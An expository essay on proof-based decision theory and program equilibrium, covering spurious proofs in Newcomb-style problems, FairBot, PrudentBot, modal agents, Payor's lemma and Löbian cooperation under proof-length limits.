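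Some simple agents test values for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only order that guarantees the best action starts with the highest possible value for every action. This order has the same effect as rule 1, because if PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would record the highest value for that action and then take an action with that value.

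Benson-Tilsen is still not satisfied with the remedy, because the agent appears to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite itself. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural counterpart is to immediately take any action whose probability is zero, but this may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal amount.

Rule 1 creates a more direct problem for an agent that wants others to verify it, because the rule stops PA from proving what the agent will do. A proof that the agent one-boxes would also prove that it doesn't two-box, and rule 1 would then make it two-box. A strict predictor that searches for proofs in PA will therefore leave box B empty, and the agent can get at most $1,000. In Slepnev's example, the agent gets its million only because the predictor runs it instead of looking for a proof.

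The rule also needs the oracle, because an ordinary program has to stop searching at some proof length and may find a spurious proof before the intended one. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev later designed an agent without an oracle, but conceded that it fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. He expected that someone could construct such a case, but had not found one.

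Even with the oracle, the agent can miss the better action if the payoffs depend on what is provable. Suppose action 2 pays $5, and action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. To choose action 1 for the right reason, the agent needs PA to prove "if I take action 1, I get $10". PA would then also prove that if the agent takes action 1, PA has no proof that it doesn't. The contrapositive is that if PA proves the agent doesn't take action 1, then it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. Rule 1 would make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it can't prove the theorem the agent needs, even though action 1 would in fact pay $10.

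A better-known puzzle of this kind, which *Pitfalls with Proofs* retells, is the troll bridge. A robot can swim across a river, which is worth 0 to it, or walk over a bridge, which is worth 1. A troll that can read the robot's code will blow up the bridge if the robot crosses for a reason that is bad by the robot's own standards. If the robot had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing would show that its reasoning was inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and the robot swims, even if an explosion would do it almost no harm. The suggested solution is for the robot to stop treating what it can deduce from "I cross" as what would happen if it crossed. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how the robot should work out what would happen.

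Another proposal blocks the spurious proofs by giving every action a small chance of occurring at random, so that PA can never prove that the agent avoids one. In Newcomb's problem, however, the world program calls the agent twice. If each call has its own source of randomness, an accidental one-boxing in the second call gives no information about the first, and the agent concludes that the contents of the box don't depend on its choice. If both calls share one source, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

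### Agents that can out-compute their predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher described what happens when the agent can work out the forecast before it chooses. He drew on Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The predictor can't run the agent, but it understands in general terms how the agent decides. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor, so it learns what is in box B before it chooses. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever box B contains. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves box B empty. The agent ends up with $1,000, while a program too weak to work out the forecast might have got $1 million.

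In *Example decision theory problem* (2011), Slepnev formalizes this "agent simulates predictor" problem. The agent examines all proofs up to some length M, and the predictor only those up to a much smaller length N. To compensate, the predictor's proof system has the extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can reason that the agent will find out the amount X in box B and prove that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + 1,000. The agent would one-box only if it had another proof that one-boxing yields more than X + 1,000. But if it then one-boxed, its proof system would be inconsistent, which the axiom rules out. So the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes.

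Readers of the post objected that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair advantage. If the agent had a matching axiom about the predictor, both systems would be inconsistent. Without the axiom, the predictor finds no proof either way, and another reader complained that the problem leaves this case undefined. In the table of defaults, the agent is an unprovable two-boxer, so a strict predictor leaves it with $1,000 as before, but a lenient one fills the box and the agent gets $1,001,000. Computing power hurts the agent only if the predictor can prove the agent will use it or requires a proof of one-boxing.

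*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two versions of the problem. In both, one side searches for proofs in PA without limit, while the other searches only up to a length N but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The versions differ only in which side is the agent and which is the predictor. If the predictor finds no proof either way, it leaves the box empty. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

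| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to N | PA, no limit | One-boxes, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to N | Two-boxes, $1,000 |

In the first version, ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then it does, because PA is sound. If the agent one-boxes, PA can prove this by tracing the agent's steps, which are bounded in number. The agent therefore has a short proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box. Since the agent halts, PA proves that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

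In the second version, the predictor stops after a bounded number of steps, and the agent can trace those steps in PA. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, the best outcome the agent can prove is $1,000 from two-boxing, so it again takes both. ZFC quickly proves that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, obtains the same two results when the agent and predictor have oracles instead of limits, so the problem is not a side effect of limiting proof length.

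A commenter on the 2015 post raises a possible defence of the agent in the second version. The agent can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so for all it can prove, the predictor may have made a mistake, and then taking both boxes looks reasonable. The commenter is still troubled that the agent proves one-boxing yields $0 and has no proof that it yields $1,000,000. This worry seems right, because an agent that has computed the contents of box B is in the same position as a player who can see into it, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. It does badly there for the same reason that CDT and EDT do.

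An agent can also lose because it is too slow. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N steps and predicts two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. If N is large and has no short description, any proof about this game needs about log N digits just to state N. An agent that tries all texts of that length needs more than N steps, so the predictor stops running it before it finds the proof that would lead it to one-box. If N has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, an agent that keeps track of its own running time can find the proof in time.

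### What the agent could do instead

The crudest remedy is a program that only returns 1. It finishes immediately, any predictor can prove what it does, and it never works out the predictor's forecast. But the designer has to know in advance which game the agent will play, and in that case the agent has little need to reason. Making the agent ignore long proofs is more flexible, but the designer would still have to specify which proofs to ignore, because in most problems a longer search leads to a better choice.

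A more general answer is policy selection, UDT's method of choosing a rule that covers every possible observation before considering the actual one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that such an agent can always do at least as well as one that starts from its observations, because "respond to what you see" is one of the rules it can choose. Here the observation is the forecast. The rule "one-box whatever the forecast is" gets a million, so the agent would still one-box after running the predictor.

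The difficulty is that the agent deduces the forecast from programs it has had from the start, rather than observing it. If it deduces the forecast before it compares rules, it will treat the forecast as fixed and two-box. If it compares rules before doing much deduction, it may not understand the game well enough to compare them properly. Policy selection by itself doesn't specify how much the agent should deduce before comparing rules.

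Policy selection is also not enough if the agent compares rules by their causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has obtained a copy of an agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can first rewrite itself so that it would refuse. The researcher would foresee this rewrite from the original code and not release the virus. But a causal agent reasons that rewriting itself can't affect what the researcher finds in the copy, so it leaves its code unchanged. Depending on what it believes about the copy, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

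Soares and Fallenstein answer that the agent should suppose, as FDT does, that its output changes in the researcher's copy too. They call such suppositions logical counterfactuals. Slepnev's proof search was an attempt to make them precise, but it was vulnerable to spurious proofs.

### Agents that do the opposite

An agent that can work out the forecast can respond to it in four ways. It can one-box regardless, two-box regardless, do what the predictor forecasts, or do the opposite. An agent that does the opposite, called a contrarian, two-boxes if box B is full and one-boxes if it is empty. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs in PA, and both the predictor and the agent have a halting oracle, so the length of proofs doesn't matter.

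| Agent's rule | Strict predictor | Lenient predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One-box regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box regardless | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Do as forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The third row follows from Löb's theorem. If PA proved that the agent one-boxes, the strict predictor would fill the box, and the agent would then one-box. PA can verify this implication from the two programs, so it proves that the agent one-boxes. If PA proved that the agent two-boxes, the lenient predictor would leave the box empty, and the agent would then two-box, so by the same reasoning PA proves that it two-boxes. The agent follows the same rule in both cases, so the $999,000 difference comes from the predictor's default.

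The contrarian corresponds to Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof. Against the strict predictor, the contrarian one-boxes if and only if PA does not prove that it one-boxes. If PA is sound, there is no such proof, so the box is empty and the contrarian takes only that box and gets nothing. Against the lenient predictor, it two-boxes if and only if PA does not prove that it two-boxes. Again there is no proof, so the box is full and the contrarian takes both it and the extra $1,000.

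A predictor can't be right about every agent if the agents can compute its forecast, because it is always wrong about its own contrarian. But the contrarian does no better than an unprovable agent that always two-boxes. Both get $1,001,000 from the lenient predictor, and the two-boxer gets $1,000 from the strict one, where the contrarian gets nothing. The contrarian also has to finish computing the forecast before it acts. If the predictor has more computing power, the contrarian runs out of time and needs its own default action, which the predictor may be able to prove it will take.

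## Two programs that each look for a proof about the other

In a program game, each program is both an agent and a predictor, because it acts on what it can work out about an opponent that is doing the same. The oldest solution only compares the two programs' texts, without forecasting what the opponent will do. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz reached the same solution in 2004, when he introduced program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot.

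### Comparing texts

CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text for the comparison. Programmers can provide one by quining, a technique in which a program assembles its source code from a template that it contains. (The diagonal lemma does the same job for sentences.)

If both players submit the same CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets 0 if his new program defects or −1 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can change his action without affecting the other's. Here he has to change his program to change his action, and the other program defects in response.

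Two unconditional defectors are also a program equilibrium, because a player who faces one gets at most 0 whatever program he submits. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if two fixed actions are an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always take those actions are a program equilibrium. Reading source code therefore makes cooperation possible without ruling out mutual defection.

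CliqueBot's weakness is that it ignores what the opponent's program does. Suppose one player adds a comment to his copy, which the computer ignores. His program still works the same way, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and both players get 0. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected on each other. A designer could give her program a list of other texts to accept, but she would have to know each one in advance and make sure that each would cooperate with her modified program.

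### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It has no limit on proof length, so LaVictoire and colleagues give it an oracle that reports whether a proof exists. (For programs that have to stop searching, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length.)

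If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates, and a sound system proves only true statements, so the opponent does cooperate.

FairBot can be exploited if its proof system is unsound. For example, a FairBot could search for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent but proves some false statements. Suppose the opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The opponent always defects, but the system uses its false axiom to prove that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets −1.

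Now take two FairBots that different people have written in different languages. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. The source code shows this, because the second program cooperates if there is a proof of A, and the first if there is a proof of B.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
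3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. If the two programs are identical, A and B are the same sentence, and the argument reduces to "□A → A, therefore A".

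The two FairBots don't need the same proof system, as long as both systems contain a common core, such as PA, in which the derivation can be carried out. The FairBot with the false axiom will cooperate with a FairBot that searches in PA+1, although the first has the axiom that PA is inconsistent and the second has the axiom that PA is consistent.

### Why the regress ends in cooperation

It is not obvious that either search can succeed. The first FairBot seems to need a proof that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and no finite text can contain an endless chain. One might therefore expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, which seems consistent because each program defects if it finds no proof.

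The derivation avoids the chain because it doesn't follow either search step by step. Line 4 states only that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs cooperate. PA can prove this from the source code without first settling whether such a proof exists. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof, using a sentence that refers to its own provability. The programs have no influence over what PA proves, and PA does prove that they cooperate, so the story in which both searches fail is false.

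The outcome is cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The result is reversed for a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When this program plays a copy of itself, a proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and both defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for programs with a proof budget, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in both programs swaps them in the outcome.

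Two FairBots are a program equilibrium. A player could get more than 2 only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, and soundness rules that out.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, because PA easily proves what such a program will do. It gets 2, while a defector would get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to remove it. PrudentBot cooperates only if two checks succeed:

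- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

The first check makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. The second screens out opponents that would cooperate with anyone.

The second check needs PA+1 because of opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires the consistency of PA, which PA+1 has as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could never prove that FairBot defects against a defector, so it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against its own copies. Using PA+1 for both checks wouldn't restore cooperation between copies, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency either. The second check therefore has to use a stronger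 system than the first.

To work out the match between PrudentBot and FairBot, let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector.
2. PA can verify the proof in line 1, so PA proves that PrudentBot's second check succeeds.
3. Only the first check remains, so PA proves □B → A.
4. From FairBot's source code, PA proves □A → B.
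5. By the same argument as for two FairBots, PA proves A and B.

PrudentBot's match against itself differs only in line 1. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional defector because its first check fails, and PA+1 can prove that the check fails. Both copies therefore pass the second check, and Löb's theorem again shows that they cooperate.

Against an unconditional cooperator, PrudentBot's first check succeeds. The second check requires a proof that the cooperator defects against a defector. This is false, so PA+1 cannot prove it if PA+1 is sound. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3.

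The table gives the payoff to the program named on the left.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

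Against these five opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* also calls a FairBot paired with a PrudentBot a strong equilibrium, meaning that the players can't do better even by switching programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation. But Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, since their players exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

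### Defecting on an unconditional cooperator

Barasz and colleagues argue that people who think it virtuous to cooperate with a program that always cooperates are treating the program too much like a person. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make him ill enough to need a hospital, where it might start a serious outbreak, but cold viruses almost never do this. With suitable payoffs, he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, and the virus always cooperates. To cooperate with it, he would have to go out and infect his friends in return for its not making him sicker, which nobody would feel obliged to do.

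The example assumes that we don't care what happens to a virus. Barasz and colleagues accept that if a player cared about the virus as much as about his friends' health, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This answers the moral objection as far as the mathematics goes, because the payoffs already include everything a player cares about. Someone who hates taking advantage of a trusting opponent wouldn't value doing so at 3.

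A practical objection that is harder to answer is that PrudentBot can treat a conditional cooperator as an unconditional one. Take a FairBot that searches in PA+1. It defects against an unconditional defector, but proving this requires the assumption that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove. PrudentBot's second check therefore fails, and both programs defect and get 0, while an ordinary FairBot would have got 2. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system for the second check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. Any particular system will still miss some conditional cooperators, though.

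PrudentBot's payoff is 1 higher than FairBot's against each unconditional cooperator and 2 lower against each conditional cooperator that PrudentBot fails to recognise. PrudentBot's second check therefore raises its overall payoff only if more than two thirds of the programs that would cooperate with FairBot but fail the check are unconditional cooperators.

Other programs might also penalise PrudentBot for exploiting unconditional cooperators. FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 0 against a program that cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs which respond to how their opponents treat third parties would arise naturally. That seems right for most such programs, but people shun those who exploit trusting people and may well design programs to do the same.

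PrudentBot gives designers a reason to make cooperation conditional, because an unconditional cooperator gets −1 per game against it. In a population of FairBots, by contrast, an unconditional cooperator gets 2 per game, just as a FairBot does, so it can spread and make defection profitable again.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. The action of a modal agent depends only on which statements about its opponent are provable. Those statements can be about what the opponent does against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. Provability logic, the logic of □, can express such a rule as a formula. For an opponent X, the two formulas are:

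- FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).
- PrudentBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(if PA is consistent, X defects against an unconditional defector).

The second half of PrudentBot's formula expresses a proof in PA+1 as a proof in PA that assumes PA is consistent.

Arbital's *Modal combat* describes how to find the outcome of a match by substituting the opponent's formula into the agent's own and evaluating the result. Each action then depends on statements about itself, but the definition still has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. A theorem of provability logic guarantees this because every mention of an action is inside a □.

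You can work out the solution on paper with a list of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call a Kripke frame. The sentence □p counts as true at a level if p is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □p is true there for every p, even "0 = 1". "PA is consistent" is therefore false at level 0 and true at every higher level.

| Action | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
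|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against an unconditional defector | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against an unconditional cooperator | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

Each row eventually stops changing, and its final value is what the program does. The level where it settles shows how strong a system must be to prove the result. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, but proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires at least PA+1, and proving that PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator requires at least PA+2.

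The calculation is mechanical, and LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does it efficiently. An ordinary computer can therefore work out what an unlimited FairBot would do against any other modal agent, even though no real computer could run one. Duclaux and colleagues mention that Berns (2026) has formalized modal agents in the proof assistant Lean.

A modal agent treats two opponents alike if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that they act alike against every program, even if their source code is worded differently. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with an extra comment.

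This indifference to wording means that no modal agent can exploit JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot act alike against every opponent, so a modal agent treats them the same way, and FairBot is unexploitable. But a program that cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches FairBot's can exploit JustBot, because JustBot doesn't check how its opponent treats JustBot itself.

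### What modal agents cannot do

PrudentBot checks both how its opponent acts toward PrudentBot and how it acts toward an unconditional defector. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must check some third program if it is to both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator.

Suppose an agent reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates, so such a proof must exist. PA can verify that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. PA proves the same of an unconditional cooperator. The agent's formula depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards it, which is the same for both opponents, so the agent also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

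The theorem still applies if the agent's formula also mentions the agent's own action, because Barasz and colleagues show that any such formula is equivalent to one that doesn't. For example, the agent might check whether the opponent would still cooperate if there were a proof that the agent defects. This is closer to what a designer wants to know than how the opponent treats some other program.

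Modal agents also have a fixed limit on what they can predict, and some agents in the WaitFairBot family are beyond that limit. For each whole number K, WaitFairBot-K cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that X cooperates with it. (PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.) Mathematicians who accept PA generally accept that PA+K is consistent, so the first condition never prevents cooperation. It only makes cooperation harder to prove, because any proof that WaitFairBot-K cooperates also proves that PA+K is consistent, which PA+K itself can't prove.

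FairBot searches only in PA, so it finds no proof that any member of the family will cooperate, and both sides defect. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot-0 but not with WaitFairBot-1, and searching in a stronger system raises this limit without removing it. Barasz and colleagues state more generally that any modal agent that defects against an unconditional defector fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot-K once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof.

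The result rules out a modal agent that is safe against defectors and cooperates with every conditional cooperator. Its practical importance is less clear, because a designer who hoped to meet similar programs would have little reason to submit a WaitFairBot. Two copies of the same WaitFairBot defect on each other, since each would need a proof in PA+K that PA+K is consistent.

### Payor's lemma

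Löb's theorem needs a specially constructed sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a route to cooperation that does without one, and Critch applied it to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). **Payor's lemma: if PA proves "□(□x → x) → x", then PA proves x.**

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch reads "□x → x" as saying that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. The condition of the lemma then means that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

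1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, any "if" sentence that ends in x is true.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by facts (a) and (b) about □, which are that PA can verify its own proofs and can combine them.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the condition of the lemma.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by (a).
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

The proof of Payor's Lemma needs neither the diagonal lemma nor fact (c), that provable sentences are provably provable. Payor's Lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes. In many of these logics, □ doesn't mean provability. Critch estimates that proving group cooperation takes about six lines with Payor's Lemma, and about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem.

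In Critch's version, the three programs can use different proof systems, provided that each system extends PA. The sentence □x now means that all three systems prove x. Each program cooperates if its own system proves "□x → x", so if all three systems prove it, all three programs cooperate. This implication is the condition of the lemma, so it follows that everyone cooperates. The group could also cooperate if each program looked for a proof about the others, but the argument would then have to nest statements about one program's reasoning inside statements about another's.

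A reader of Critch's post worried that "□x → x" is also true when □x is false. A program would then cooperate if it proved that no proof of group cooperation exists, which looks reckless. This can't happen if PA is consistent, because PA then can't prove that any particular sentence lacks a proof. Doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

For two players, Payor's approach leads back to FairBot. Payor's version of the program cooperates if PA proves "if there is a proof that I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Let A stand for its own cooperation and B for the opponent's, so that A ↔ □(□A → B). A commenter on Critch's post showed that this is equivalent to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B:

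- If □B, then □(□A → B), because B makes the "if" sentence true. So A.
- If A, then □A, because A is equivalent to the existence of a proof, and PA can verify a proof that exists. By the same reasoning, □□A. Combining this with □(□A → B) gives □B.

The second half uses fact (c), which the lemma itself doesn't need. Payor's program is therefore unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and modal opponents treat the two alike. Payor then published five related designs in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), and later added a note that they might be closer to Löb's theorem than he had first thought. This is expected inside PA, because Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) and □x equivalent, so the two results start from equivalent conditions.

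Payor's lemma may be more useful for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that small differences between proof systems can determine whether Löbian cooperation succeeds, even for players who are almost certain that all the systems are sound. For example, PrudentBot fails to cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA+1. Löb's theorem also fails for probabilities, because a forecaster can be confident that her estimate of the chance of rain is accurate without thinking that it will rain. Payor's lemma relies on fewer assumptions, so it may be easier to extend, but *Comparing Payor & Löb* does not give a decision procedure for agents that reason with probabilities.

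## Proof searches with a length limit

DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on proof length, so it always halts. It checks every text of up to k characters and cooperates only if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. CupodBot also has a length limit, but it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it.

If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit DupocBot at any budget, for the same reason that none can exploit FairBot. CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only against opponents that defect against it. But opponents can exploit CupodBot when its budget is small. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CupodBot with a budget of 10 characters plays against an unconditional defector. No proof that the defector defects fits into 10 characters, so CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. With a budget of a billion characters, or about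 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

It is less obvious what two DupocBots do against each other. The argument that two FairBots cooperate turns proofs into longer proofs several times, and a DupocBot can't use a proof that exceeds its length limit.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

To adapt the argument, Critch keeps track of how many characters each step adds. Three costs matter:

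- Applying a general proof about all numbers to one number k adds about log k characters, because k has about that many digits.
- Joining a proof of a characters to a proof of b characters gives a proof of about a + b characters.
- If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists. Critch calls E the proof expansion function, and expects it to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems.

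Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. **By bounded Löb's theorem, if the system proves, for all k, that "p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters" implies p(k), then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.** If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

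The proof follows the unlimited one but uses a second, smaller limit g(k). Critch chooses g(k) to grow faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). Call a proof short if it has at most g(k) characters. For all sufficiently large k, the system proves each of these lines:

1. B(k) ↔ (if B(k) has a short proof, then p(k)), for a suitable B. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies B.
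2. If B(k) has a short proof, then p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. This longer proof consists of the short proof, a verification that the short proof exists, and line 1. Together they take about g(k) + E(g(k)) + log k characters, which is less than f(k) when k is large.
3. If B(k) has a short proof, then p(k), from line 2 and the theorem's condition.
4. B(k), because line 3 is the right-hand side of line 1.
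5. B(k) has a short proof. Lines 1 to 4 form one proof of fixed length that covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters.
6. p(k), from lines 5 and 3.

For two identical DupocBots with budget k, let p(k) be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The system can prove this implication from the source code for all k at once, so by the theorem it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For a particular k, the length of that proof is a constant plus about log k characters. When k is large enough, the proof fits within the budget, so both programs find it and cooperate.

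Critch proves a more general theorem that allows the programs to have different source code and different budgets. Each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it must extend its budget when the opponent's source code is long, because proofs about longer programs are longer. If E(n) is proportional to n, this extension only has to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's source code. Any two such programs cooperate if both their budgets exceed a certain threshold.

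The threshold depends on the pair, so a designer who sets her budget before she knows the opponent can't be sure it is large enough. She can't look the threshold up either. Duclaux and colleagues note that their arguments of this kind show that a threshold exists without computing it.

### What the search costs

The simplest search goes through all texts in alphabetical order, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^100 texts of 50 characters, and proofs about two programs are much longer than that.

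However, the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both DupocBots try the right proof first, they cooperate within a tiny fraction of a second. But a stored proof works only for opponents the designer foresaw, which brings back some of CliqueBot's weakness. A more flexible program could use the search heuristics of existing proof assistants. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such DupocBots could run on an ordinary computer and halt with mutual cooperation, but leave the experiment to others. Duclaux and colleagues still regard the full search as impractical. Instead of running the programs, they prove what the programs would do.

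These shortcuts help only when there is a proof to find. A DupocBot that faces a defector has to check every text within its budget before it can defect. In practice, a designer would add a time limit. The program would still be unexploitable, but it might miss proofs that a full search would find.

### Cooperation that depends on the opponent's response

When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty how two DupocBots would play against each other, around 95% answered that they would defect. Two CupodBots with large budgets do defect, as their unlimited counterparts do, although Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect CupodBot to be better at reaching mutual cooperation because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt.

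Critch and colleagues suggest that two organisations that cooperate only because they know little about each other may start to defect once they disclose how they work. They would do better to adopt DupocBot's default before disclosing anything. If each then cooperates whenever it can tell that the other will, a signed statement that both will cooperate, backed by inspection records, could be enough to make them do so. The statement would add no penalty, so it would not be a contract. The suggestion is plausible, but the theorem requires rules precise enough to reason about formally, which a company's culture does not provide.

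The result also holds for programs that act partly at random. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. With large budgets, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

DupocBot checks whether the opponent cooperates, but not whether that depends on what DupocBot does. Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It cooperates if, within its budget, it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. Two CIMCICs with large budgets cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A short proof that both cooperate would also prove the "if" sentence that each program searches for, because an "if" sentence is true whenever its second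 half is true. Both would then cooperate, so the bounded theorem applies. A CIMCIC and a DupocBot with large budgets also cooperate.

CIMCIC is also unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent does too. With no limit on proof length, its rule is equivalent to FairBot's, by the same argument as for Payor's program.

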